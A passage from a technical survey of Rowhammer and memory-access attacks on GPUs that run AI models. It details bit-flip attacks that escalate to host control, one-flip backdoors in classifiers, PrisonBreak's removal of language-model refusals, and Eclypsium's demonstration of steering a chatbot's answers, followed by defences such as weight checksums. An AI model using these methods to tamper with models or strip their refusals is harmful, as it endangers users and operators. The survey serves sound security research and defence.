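| Team | University of Toronto | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Georgia Tech and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | Junpeng Wan of Purdue University and five co-authors |
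| GPUs with bit flips | RTX A6000 | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | RTX A6000 and RTX 3060 |
| IOMMU during the attack on the host | On | Off | Off |
| Changed a model's behaviour | Yes | No | None reported |

Hu, Brown and colleagues ran the largest test in *GDDRHammer*, on 17 A6000s and eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. Sixteen of the A6000s were vulnerable, with between 233 and 4,051 bit flips per gigabyte, averaging 1,032. The method from *GPUHammer* produced an average of 44 on the same cards. The single A6000 that the Toronto researchers attacked in 2025 was therefore not unusually vulnerable. On the card that Hu and colleagues used for most of their experiments, 347 of 379 flips went from 0 to 1, the more damaging direction.

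Wan's *GeForge* reports bit flips on the RTX 3060 as well, and full access to GPU memory from a single flip. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000. The RTX 3060 is a consumer card, and most consumer GDDR6 cards do not support ECC.

GDDRHammer and GeForge reach the host's memory by changing the setting in a page table entry that distinguishes GPU memory from host memory. The GPU can then read and write the host's memory directly. Hu and colleagues needed an average of 63 seconds to do this, over 100 trials. They read and changed a secret value in another program running on the main processor, although that program made this easier by printing the value's address. An IOMMU would block this attack, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default.

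### Changing the code instead of the weights

GPUBreach is the only one of the three known to have changed a model's behaviour. Lin and colleagues attacked cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, and left the model's weights unchanged. PyTorch uses cuBLAS for many kinds of model, and the library's machine code is in GPU memory while a model is running. The researchers replaced one branch instruction, which makes the GPU jump to another part of the code, with an instruction that does nothing.

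This one change reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and VGG16, from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The programs did not crash, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

The library contained 5,436 branches. The researchers changed 1,000 of them at random over 24 hours and found none that ruined all the models. A more systematic search, using only AlexNet, found one in less than two hours, and the same change worked on the other four networks. An attacker can do this search in advance on another machine, but has to know which versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS the victim uses.

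A checksum on the weights would not detect this attack, and reloading the weights would not repair the damage, so Lin and colleagues call it stealthier than changing the weights. The cause is harder to find, but the effect is obvious because a classifier that is wrong 99.9% of the time would fail the simplest test with known pictures. A change that affected only a few inputs would be much harder to notice, but the researchers did not try to make one.

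They also used their access to copy the weights from a server running a large language model, which could help an attacker prepare the bit-flip attacks that require knowing the weights. In another test, they recovered a private cryptographic key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key was in GPU memory for less than a millisecond.

### Reaching the host with the IOMMU on

When the IOMMU is on, the GPU can access only the host memory that the driver shares with it. The GPU's control processors write messages for the driver in this shared memory. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can change these messages before the driver reads them.

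Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. One such value determines how much data the driver copies into a buffer. By making it too large, the researchers overflowed the buffer inside the operating system and gained root access (full administrator rights). They assumed that the attacker could learn some necessary memory addresses through other known leaks.

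This part of the attack depends on software errors, so Nvidia could prevent it by having the driver check everything it receives from the GPU. The researchers told Nvidia about the attack in November 2025 and recommended these checks. The checks would protect the host, but the attacker could still read and change everything in GPU memory.

### GPUThor: thousands of times as many flips

ECC would have stopped all the attacks so far, because their bit flips were too few and too scattered. In *GPUThor*, a paper for a November 2026 conference, Lin and colleagues got past ECC by producing far more bit flips.

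A Rowhammer attack on modern memory has to access both the rows next to the target, to disturb it, and decoy rows, to divert the memory's built-in countermeasure. Earlier GPU attacks accessed all of these rows about equally often, which wasted most of the accesses on decoys. Attacks on ordinary computer memory had long done better by concentrating on the rows next to the target.

Two features of GPUs had made that difficult. A GPU often merges repeated requests for the same row into one, so requesting a row more often may not activate it more often. The researchers worked out when this merging happens and how to avoid it. They also found that the countermeasure acts much less often than earlier work had assumed, which gave them longer periods to attack.

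As a result, they could activate the rows next to a target up to 110,000 times in one refresh period, 6.6 times as often as in *GPUHammer* and about nine times the number needed to flip the weakest cell on their A6000. The table shows the flips they found in four memory banks on each of four Nvidia Ampere workstation cards with ECC off. A double or triple flip means two or three flips within the same 16 bytes.

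| Card | Flips with the 2025 method | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | About 73,000 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 378,000 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

The best attacks on ordinary DDR4 memory have produced up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte, so the most vulnerable of these GPUs is now in a similar range.

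GPUThor also speeds up the page table attack when ECC is off. On the A6000, the whole process, including the search for a suitable flip, took about one minute, compared with almost 22 hours using the 2025 method.

### Why more flips defeat error correction

From the errors they observed, Lin and colleagues infer that the GPU protects each block of 16 bytes with one check byte. ECC can repair one flip in a block, so an attacker needs at least two in the same block. If N flips fall at random among B blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

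N² / (2B)

The four banks of the A5000 contain about 16.8 million blocks. For 94,389 flips, the formula predicts 265 double flips, close to the 306 that the researchers found. For the 658 flips from the 2025 method, it predicts 0.013. GPUThor weakened ECC so much because the number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips.

The inferred code may not be exactly right. A code that repairs every single flip and detects every double flip needs nine check bits for 16 bytes of data, but one check byte provides only eight. Either the GPU stores more check information than the researchers think, or it treats some double flips as single ones.

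Even when a code has enough check bits, three flips can look exactly like one, as in the earlier example with four data bits. The memory controller then flips a correct bit and records a successful repair. Lin and colleagues observed this on their A6000 with ECC on. The GPU counted a triple flip as a corrected error and changed a fourth bit, and the program continued with the wrong data.

### Ten milliseconds with faulty data

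A double flip is easier to produce, but the GPU detects it. On these cards, the driver then stops every program on the GPU, and the GPU can't be used until someone resets it.

The driver does not respond immediately, however. Lin and colleagues found that kernels already running on the GPU continue for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detects the error, and that it still gives them the faulty data. If that data is a page table entry, the GPU uses it to translate addresses. In 10 milliseconds, even a program that waits about 300 nanoseconds for each memory access could make more than 30,000 accesses.

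The attacker cannot request new memory after the error, so they must prepare everything beforehand, including a page table at the location where the faulty entry will point. Predicting this location is difficult because the controller often flips additional bits when it tries to repair the error. The researchers found between 2 and 13 wrong bits after each detected error, averaging about five. After the preparation, they changed the host's memory and gained root access in less than a millisecond. They kept this access after the GPU stopped.

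### What the attack can do when ECC is on

The researchers tested four banks of the A6000 with ECC on and recorded 94 detected errors and one silent error, the triple flip. Of these, 26 detected errors and the silent one were suitable for attacking a page table. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the attack then gained control of memory in less than two minutes.

An attacker has no time limit if the error goes undetected, so they can use the slower driver attack, which works with the IOMMU on. A detected error leaves them only 10 milliseconds, so the researchers could take over the host only with the IOMMU off.

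| ECC | IOMMU | Attacks that took over the host |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | GDDRHammer, GeForge |
| Off | On | GPUBreach |
| On | Off | GPUThor, with a detected double flip or the silent triple flip |
| On | On | GPUThor, with the silent triple flip |

The only evidence for the last row is one silent error on one card. The A6000 was the only model on which the researchers gained root access with ECC enabled, because they could not enable ECC on the other three. They counted the 387 double and two triple flips with ECC disabled. They expect that ECC would have wrongly repaired the triple flips but did not observe this on that card, though CyberInsider and The Next Web both describe it as having happened.

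With ECC on, they also assumed that the GPU had a single user, so they did not show that one customer could attack another on a shared card. They did not change a model either. A detected error would be a poor way to change weights directly, because the GPU stops within 10 milliseconds and the operator has to reload the model. The greater danger is that an attacker with root access to the host can alter the stored model or the software that runs it.

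Crashing the GPU is much easier. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one detected error per hour of attack. Lin and colleagues estimate that if each reset took 0.3 hours, a typical repair time in the cloud, the machine would be unavailable almost 23% of the time. The GPU also replaces each failing row with a spare, but it has only eight spares per bank. At the ninth detected error in a bank, after less than 18 hours of attack, the card reported that it qualified for replacement. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card under warranty.

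### Which types of memory are vulnerable

So far, researchers have attacked GPUs successfully only through GDDR6 memory, and only on some cards from the Ampere generation.

| Memory | GPUs with bit flips | GPUs tested without bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere generation | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, laptop RTX 3080 |
| GDDR6, newer Ada generation | None | L4, L40, several workstation cards |
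| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

Hu and colleagues list the memory of their eight Ada cards as GDDR6X, while Lin and colleagues describe the Ada workstation cards as having newer GDDR6. Neither team found bit flips on its Ada cards. Tom's Hardware also reports unsuccessful tests on cards with GDDR7, although none of the 25 cards that Hu and colleagues tested had that memory.

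These negative results are reassuring but not conclusive. Lin and colleagues tested only 1 GB of memory on each additional GPU, using attacks developed for the vulnerable cards. They suggest the other cards may have different countermeasures, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome. The A6000 itself seemed to have very few weak cells in 2025. HBM2 chips have also had bit flips, though only in laboratory tests.

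GDDR7 and the newer HBM3 have on-die ECC, which would make an attack harder to develop because it hides single flips from the attacker. However, attackers have already defeated on-die ECC in DDR5 computer memory. Lin and colleagues leave attacks on GPUs with these newer memories to future work. The lack of a successful attack on HBM matters most for large AI companies, since most large data-centre AI chips use HBM.

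### Nvidia's August 2026 notice

Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and kept it secret until August, when Nvidia published new guidance. In 2025, Nvidia had mainly recommended ECC. According to OSG, the new notice treats ECC as only one of several measures:

- switching on ECC wherever the GPU supports it
- switching on the host's IOMMU and checking that it works
- using data-centre products where security is especially important
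- watching for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows
- reviewing who shares each GPU and how well their programs are separated

OSG warns that a driver update cannot fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware. It also reports Nvidia's view that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host.

This advice is sensible because, with both protections on, an attacker needs a rare triple flip instead of an ordinary double one. But the IOMMU does not protect the weights or code in GPU memory, and both *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* describe ways around it. The IOMMU would be a stronger barrier if the driver also checked the messages it receives from the GPU.

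Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine a detected error to the program it affects, so an attacker cannot easily crash other users' programs. An attacker could still cause silent errors if they could produce triple bit flips in these GPUs' memory.

### Stronger codes and better memory

A stronger code could detect the triple flips that ECC now misses. A standard code that corrects two flips and detects three needs 17 check bits for 16 bytes of data, about twice as many as the GPUs appear to use. The check bits would take up about 13% as much space as the data, compared with 6.25% now, and checking them would probably slow the memory further. Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill, a type of server code that can recover data even when an entire memory chip fails, but they warn that it would also use more storage and reduce speed.

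An attacker would then need four flips in one block. If the A5000's flips were randomly distributed at the rate Lin and colleagues measured, the chance of finding even one such block on the whole card would be less than 10%. But this protection could weaken quickly, since doubling the number of flips would make such blocks 16 times as common.

Other remedies prevent the flips instead of repairing them. With refresh management, the memory controller counts activations in each bank and pauses access to the bank when the count gets too high, so the memory can refresh rows at risk. The GDDR6 standard already includes this feature, and some GDDR6X chips use it, which may help explain why the RTX 4090 had no flips. The pauses leave programs less time to access memory. The feature also works only if the controller uses it, and Hu and colleagues cite studies that found the memory controllers of processors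 with DDR5 do not.

Per-row activation counting is more precise because it identifies the rows under attack. When one row's count reaches a limit, the memory chip signals the controller to stop and allow extra refreshes. An attacker cannot use decoys to hide an attack if every row has its own counter. However, Lin and colleagues write that the overhead of such defences on GPUs is still unexplored, and new memory chips will not protect existing cards.

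Those owners can monitor errors. A healthy card should have few corrected errors, so a sudden increase may mean an attacker is searching for weak cells. The search on the A6000 took about four days, which would give an attentive operator time to react. Lin and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this monitoring. The GPU replaces a row only after it detects an error, so row replacements don't reveal silent errors. The counter of corrected errors also becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops increasing, so an operator has to check it regularly and investigate early.

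### Protecting the page tables

Nvidia could also change the driver to protect page tables on existing cards. The driver could keep them in a separate part of memory, far from any row that a program can access, or place them at random locations. Hu and colleagues warn that the separation has to follow the physical layout of the memory, because rows with distant addresses can be neighbours on the chip.

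Lin and colleagues also considered restricting the small memory pages that GPUBreach used to control where page tables were placed. The attack would then need more memory than most GPUs have, but accessing data shared between the GPU and the host could take up to 256 times as long. A more direct protection is to store a cryptographic code with each page table so that the GPU can detect a changed entry before using it. A Rowhammer attacker cannot calculate the correct code for the changed entry without the secret key.

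These measures would prevent a bit flip from giving an attacker control of all GPU memory, but they would not protect the weights. An attacker could still damage the weights directly, as in *GPUHammer*, and when ECC is off would now have thousands of times as many flips to choose from.

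## 2024 to 2026: from lost accuracy to answers the attacker chooses

When a classifier suddenly mislabels almost every picture, its operator will probably notice and undo the damage by reloading the weights. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs to change only the answers they care about. This is fairly easy for someone who can write any value to any weight, but much harder with Rowhammer, because the attacker has to do it with a handful of flipped bits.

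### A backdoor from ten flips, then from one

*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes the first backdoor put into a classifier with Rowhammer on actual hardware. Earlier work had assumed that Rowhammer could precisely flip any chosen bit. Flipping 10 of the 2.2 million bits in ResNet-20, the small network from the earlier bit-flip studies, made it put more than 90% of pictures with the trigger into the attacker's category. Its accuracy on other pictures stayed at about 90%.

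The attack allowed at most one flip in each page of memory because weak cells are rare. *ROBBIN* (2026), a later paper on Rowhammer backdoors, cites a figure of 0.05% of all cells. At that rate, a chosen position is weak in about one page in 2,000. An ordinary page has 4,096 bytes, so an attacker would expect to find a match within about 8 MB of memory. Two chosen positions are both weak in only one page in 4 million, so finding a match would take about 16 GB. If the ten flips are in ten different pages, the attacker can find a match for each page separately.

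OneFlip, which researchers at George Mason University presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, adds a backdoor to a model with full-precision weights by flipping a single bit. Unlike the 2023 one-flip attack on quantised models, it does not require the attacker to influence training.

The attack changes a weight in the last layer, which computes the score of each category from numbers called features. If the features are h1 to hn, the score of the attacker's category is

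score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wn × hn + b

OneFlip makes one of these weights larger and uses a trigger that makes the matching feature unusually large. Flipping the top exponent bit would not work, because the weight would become so enormous that it would affect nearly every picture. A lower exponent bit causes a moderate change. For example, the weight 0.09375 has a stored exponent of 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping its only 0 after the first position gives 127, and the weight becomes 1.5. With made-up values for the feature, its contribution to the score changes as follows:

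| Input | Feature | Contribution before the flip | Contribution after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Picture with the trigger | 10 | 0.94 | 15 |

The flip adds only 0.28 to the attacker's category's score for an ordinary picture, which will seldom change the prediction. When the trigger is present, it adds about 14, usually enough to make the model predict that category. Before the flip, the trigger has little effect, so someone who tested the saved model would find nothing even if they knew the trigger.

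The researchers tested OneFlip on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on several kinds of network. The attack success rate averaged 99.6%. Accuracy on other inputs fell by 0.06% on average, or about 6 images in 10,000, too few for users to notice. The attacker must know the model's weights to choose the bit and design the trigger, and must be able to run a program on the same machine.

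### The flips an attacker did not want

The loss of accuracy can be this small only if the rest of the model stays intact. *ROBBIN* points out that Rowhammer also flips other weak cells near the target, and that neither OneFlip nor the 2021 attack accounts for all of them.

A rough calculation shows how serious this could be. If 0.05% of cells are weak, a page with one suitable cell has about 15 other weak ones. The page holds 1,024 FP32 weights, so each weak cell has a 1 in 32 chance of lining up with a top exponent bit. If half of the cells flip from 0 to 1, the probability that at least one of them makes a weight enormous is

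1 − (63/64)^15 ≈ 21%

The attacker can reject pages with this problem, but that leaves fewer suitable pages. A flip in another exponent bit or in a sign bit can also damage the backdoor, so the true risk to it is higher.

*ROBBIN* concludes that earlier attacks are unreliable, because their published results typically come from one favourable outcome on one device and do not carry over to other memory chips. It designs the backdoor around all the bits that flip on the target device, so the attacker has to examine that device's memory before preparing the attack and may have to start again if the victim moves to another machine.

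GPUThor flipped about one bit in 75,000 on the A6000 graphics card, compared with one in 2,000 in these calculations. At that lower rate, an attacker would cause fewer unwanted flips but would also be less likely to find a cell that flips where it is needed.

### Flipping bits in the compiled program

OneFlip requires the attacker to know the weights, which companies often keep secret. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes an attack on the machine code that a compiler produces from the model. For this attack, the attacker needs to know only the model's structure. Many companies use a published structure even if they train their own weights.

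Machine code encodes the model's structure as loops, sizes and memory addresses. Suppose a loop adds the 147 products for each output of ResNet-18's first convolution, and the code stores 147 as 10010011. Flipping the first bit gives 00010011, or 19, so the program skips 128 of the 147 products at every position in every picture. The flip has the same effect whatever the weights are, so an attacker can test such flips on other models with the same structure.

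*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* examines 16 compiled programs from two compilers, TVM and Glow, and reports attacks on real DDR4 memory. An average of 1.4 bit flips reduced a model to random guessing. Of the Rowhammer attacks, 71.1% needed only one flip and 95.6% needed no more than three. Quantised models were also vulnerable, because storing weights as small integers limits how far a flip can change a weight but doesn't protect the program's instructions.

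Defences that check only the weights would miss both this attack and the change to Nvidia's matrix library in *GPUBreach*. In both cases, the researchers destroyed the model's accuracy but did not choose its answers. Choosing them by changing code would be much harder with Rowhammer. ImpNet's backdoor in BERT added about 600 lines to one function, and flipping a few bits cannot add that much code. It could only alter existing instructions, and the attacker would need to find one whose failure happens to help.

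### One bit can ruin a language model

Language models have so many weights that researchers often expected random bit flips to do them little harm. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested this on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. It ran 500 trials, each flipping bits at random at a rate of 0.03%, and measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words its prediction is spread across at each step.

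Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%). In the worst trial it reached 6,442, meaning the model could barely predict the next word. The researchers then found individual bits that could cause such a collapse on their own.

The results suggest how rare these bits are. Suppose that every collapse came from a single critical bit and that the model has n of them. A trial that flips a share q of all bits misses every critical one with probability

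(1 − q)^n

With q = 0.0003 and a miss rate of 94.8%, n is about 180. The model has hundreds of millions of bits, so flipping one at random will almost certainly do no serious damage, but an attacker who knows where the critical bits are needs to flip only one.

It is less obvious why a single flip can have such a large effect in an 8-bit model, since it changes one weight by a limited amount. A likely reason is that language models produce a few intermediate values that are far larger than the rest. If a weight multiplies a value of 1,000, increasing the weight by 1 adds 1,000 to the resulting sum.

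Larger models have critical bits as well. *TFL* (2026) summarises SBFA, a 2025 attack in which one flip severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Galil and colleagues similarly ruined a reasoning model with two sign flips. These studies show what happens once a chosen bit has flipped, but whether an attacker can flip it depends on the memory.

The attacker may not need to steal the weights to find such a bit. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) notes that developers often reuse an open language model as the core of a system that also processes images. An attacker could study the public model and then attack the product built on it, much as Hong and colleagues did with image classifiers that shared their early layers.

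The same paper finds that the loss of accuracy does not fully describe a flip's effect. For example, two damaged models could each get 10% more questions wrong, with one making its extra mistakes at random and the other giving wrong answers to nearly every question about medicine dosages. The second would be far more dangerous and could be more useful to an attacker.

### Changing what a language model writes

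PrisonBreak, an attack published in December 2024, removes a language model's refusals. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it does not erase what the model knows about them. According to *TFL*, fewer than 25 bit flips made models produce harmful content. The models otherwise worked much as before, so a user asking ordinary questions would have no reason to suspect an attack.

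The researchers chose the bits and measured the effect on ten open models, whose weights anyone can download. In a later version of the work, they also used Rowhammer to carry out the attack on a graphics card with GDDR6 memory, removing the refusals of five models. This is the most direct evidence that Rowhammer on a GPU can change how a language model behaves without ruining the model. The attacker has to know the weights, so the result applies mainly to companies that run open models or close copies of them.

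Changed weights affect every user until the operator reloads the model, whereas a prompt that tricks a chatbot affects only the attacker's own conversation. The change makes the model more willing to answer all kinds of harmful requests, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the answers.

Other work tries to gain more control over the answers. SilentStriker, another attack that *TFL* summarises, makes a model give wrong answers in fluent language, which users are less likely to notice than the nonsense a ruined model produces. But the attacker still cannot choose which wrong answer appears. The attack in *TFL* itself aims to give the attacker control over specific outputs.

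It helps that a language model's choice of words can depend on small differences. At each step the model gives every possible next word a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. If only two words are plausible and the first leads the second by d, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the model is choosing between "likely" and "unlikely", and "likely" has a probability of 20%. Adding 2 to the score for "likely" raises its probability to about 65%. An attacker can therefore change the model's answer while the sentence stays grammatical. Since each word influences the ones that follow, the model may then give reasons for its new answer.

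It is hard to raise that score for one question without raising it for thousands of others, because many questions use the same weights. The attacker has to look for bits that affect the chosen question much more than the rest. The results therefore have to include how well the model still answers other questions, as well as the number of successful answers, because an attack that changes one forecast and also spoils the model's arithmetic would soon attract attention.

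Researchers have also reduced what the attacker has to know. *Invisible Hands* (2025) explains that attackers usually pick the bits to flip using an offline copy of the model, which requires the weights and suitable data, and then use Rowhammer to flip the same bits in the running copy. It proposes a way to steer language models without the weights, data or gradients that earlier searches relied on. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) has the same aim for quantised networks. If such methods become reliable, keeping a model's weights secret will offer less protection.

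*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) goes furthest in reducing the number of flips, reporting that a single flip in the quantised weights of popular open models can lead to factual errors, weaker reasoning or harmful content. An attacker who can make a model produce harmful content still has far less control than one who can choose its answer to a particular question. The evidence is strongest for ruining language models, good for weakening their refusals and much weaker for making them say something specific by flipping a few bits.

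### Eclypsium's demonstration

An attacker who can write directly to the machine's memory does not face these limits. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium used such access to change particular answers from a language model. CNN reported this on 29 October in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers* (Lyngaas, 2026).

Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights so that the model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In Eclypsium's second example, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical help. The attack took less than a minute and gave the user no sign of tampering, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report.

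An attacker might want to change answers like these. A forecast has no correct value that a user could look up, and a patient who asks for advice is unlikely to know that it is wrong. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's story, calls the rise in the Taiwan forecast significant but gives no figure. Two examples also cannot show how often the altered models gave the desired answer when someone worded the question differently, or how much their other answers changed, both of which academic studies of backdoors report.

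The short time is plausible because an attacker could prepare new weights in advance, by retraining a copy of the model, and then write only the changed parts to the victim's memory. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical size in a language model with several billion weights, takes up about 34 million bytes in a 16-bit format. Copying it at one gigabyte per second would take about 0.03 seconds. Most of the work is in preparing the change and getting access to the machine.

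International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the company's own report, which assumes that the attacker controls a "sufficiently privileged component" of the machine. Such a component can change a model after the usual checks have finished. Those checks confirm that the right files were loaded, but don't detect later changes in memory. The report includes system prompts, the operator's standing instructions to the model, among the things an attacker could alter. Because these are written in ordinary language, changing them would require no knowledge of the weights.

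Kalaycı is more specific about the component. The attacker needs access to one of two devices:

- *Data processing unit (DPU):* a processor that handles network traffic and storage for a server. An attacker who controls it can read and change code and data in the server's memory.
- *Baseboard management controller (BMC):* a small separate computer on the server's motherboard, which administrators use to manage the machine remotely.

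The attack also requires certain protections to be off. Of the four attacker positions, it falls under privileged access to the host, which the attacker gains through a device beside the main processor instead of through the operating system. The demonstration shows that someone with this access can steer a model's answers on a chosen subject without changing the stored files. Because the attacker can write whole weights, the demonstration adds nothing to what is known about how easily bits flip or how fragile models are.

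### Nvidia's reply and the outside experts

Eclypsium used an Nvidia computing platform but said that other companies' hardware was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block these attacks. One such protection, the IOMMU, can restrict both DPUs and GPUs.

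Both companies can be right, because Eclypsium's attack works when the protections are off and Nvidia's reply concerns machines that have them on. Kalaycı reports Eclypsium's view that the controls work only as well as operators configure and use them. The practical risk therefore depends on how many AI servers run without these protections, which neither company's argument establishes. Schneier on Security noted that the IOMMU is off by default on many systems, which is a reason for concern.

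CNN asked two independent hardware security experts to review the findings, and according to Kalaycı, the experts considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Their review supports the claim that the attack is technically possible, but it does not measure how likely the attack is or replace tests of the altered models by other researchers. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

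Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform for verifying GPUs, servers and their management controllers, which it says leading AI cloud providers use. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) says that Nvidia partnered with the company on the demonstration, and Eclypsium (2025) announced the previous December that it had joined Nvidia's programme for startups. Nvidia's participation makes a basic technical mistake less likely. But Nvidia was also promoting a new security platform at the time, so both companies stood to gain from attention to the problem.

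### How attackers could get this access

Independent evidence shows that attackers could realistically get in through management controllers. These controllers are attractive targets because they work even when the server is off and can install new firmware, the low-level software built into a device. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers examined the firmware of controllers used in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits.

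Operators are supposed to keep these controllers on a separate, private network, but many do not. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from manufacturers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Its scans found about 86,000 controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The figure covers servers of all kinds, so it does not show how many run AI models.

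Attackers have already used at least one such flaw, which lets someone remotely bypass the login of a widely used management controller. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. Cyber Security News describes it as reportedly the first management controller flaw on that list.

### Has anyone altered a model in memory outside a laboratory?

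The exploited flaw shows that attackers break into the kind of device that Eclypsium's scenario starts from. But none of the studies or news reports discussed here describes a real attacker altering a model's weights or compiled code in memory, whether with Rowhammer or with privileged access. Eclypsium's altered answers came from a demonstration, and researchers ran the bit-flip attacks on their own machines.

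A successful attack could leave very little for anyone to report, so a lack of reports is weaker reassurance than it may seem. Changed weights disappear from memory when the operator restarts the program, and the stored files look normal throughout. An operator who investigated a strange answer the next day would probably find the model unaltered and might dismiss the answer as one of the ordinary mistakes language models often make.

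However, an attacker who controls a server usually has simpler options, such as stealing the model or its users' data, demanding a ransom, or changing the answers in the software that passes them on. Altering weights in memory makes sense mainly for someone who wants to influence particular answers for a long time without being discovered. 何 reports that Eclypsium names states such as China, Russia and the United States as possible attackers of this kind. Anyone who already controls the server is even less likely to use Rowhammer, which alters weights less precisely. Rowhammer matters most where an attacker can run a program on a shared GPU but has no other way to reach the victim's model.

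## Checking weights and machines while a model runs

To catch a change that exists only in memory, the operator has to check the model, the machine or the answers while the model is running. The usual protection for model files is a digital signature, which is checked before the model runs.

### Signed model files

To sign a model, the publisher runs the file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short number called a hash. Changing a single bit of ResNet-18's 47 million bytes would give a completely different hash. The publisher then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that their copy is the one the publisher signed.

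Checking the signature on a model's weight file stops an attacker from replacing the file on a download site or on the user's disk. It does not help if the publisher is the attacker, as in DcL-BD, or if an infected compiler adds a backdoor later. The signature also no longer protects the weights once the program has copied them into GPU memory.

Compiling or quantising a model changes its weights, so the operator cannot check them by hashing the GPU's memory and comparing the result with the signature. The operator instead needs a new reference, calculated just after loading. If someone has already tampered with the weights by then, the reference will include the change.

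### Checksums on the weights

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes a checksum for networks with 8-bit weights. The checksum targets attacks that use progressive bit search, a 2019 method for finding the most damaging bits to flip. In ResNet-18, 91% of the bits this method chose were the top bit of a weight, so the checksum concentrates on that bit.

RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups of, for example, 512. It adds up each group to get a sum M and keeps only two bits:

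S1 = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

S2 = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

Here "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, so a single such flip always changes S1. For example, the weights 5, −3, 20 and 7 add up to 29, so both bits are 0. Flipping the top bit of 5 turns it into −123 and the sum into −99. Dividing −99 by 128 and rounding down gives −1, so S1 becomes 1.

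Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes S2 but not S1. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, which an attacker could exploit. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to negate before adding them up, and forms each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, so the attacker does not know which flips would cancel.

The program recalculates the two bits whenever it fetches weights from memory. If the new bits differ from the stored ones, it sets the whole group of weights to zero. Most weights are close to zero, so this does much less harm than one very wrong weight.

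Li and colleagues attacked an 8-bit ResNet-18 100 times with ten bit flips each, and RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten. The flips reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. Setting the weights in the affected groups to zero raised accuracy to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights and 66.33% with groups of 128. An operator who can tolerate a short interruption would do better to reload the model.

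With groups of 512, the stored bits took up 5.6 KB and the checks added 1.8% to the running time. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard code for detecting errors, needed 36.4 KB and added almost 10%. These times come from a simulation of a small eight-core processor, so they are a poor guide to the slowdown on a GPU.

RADAR takes little computation because it checks for only one kind of damage, flips in a weight's top bit. An attacker who avoids that bit can still ruin ResNet-20, but needs about 30 flips instead of 10. Li and colleagues propose storing a third bit to catch flips in the second-highest bit. RADAR's formulas do not suit floating-point weights, which OneFlip attacks. A cryptographic hash would detect any change in any number format, but takes more computation.

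A checksum also works only on data that should stay the same, such as weights, the machine code of kernels and an operator's system prompt.

### How often to check

Suppose a GPU holds 70 GB of weights and can read 3.35 TB per second, the speed of an H100's memory. Reading all the weights once takes

70 GB / 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.021 seconds

One full check a second would therefore use about 2% of the memory's bandwidth, plus some computation. The RTX A6000, where Rowhammer attacks have worked, has slower memory. It reads 768 GB per second, so checking all 48 GB would take about 63 milliseconds, and one check a second would use about 6% of the bandwidth.

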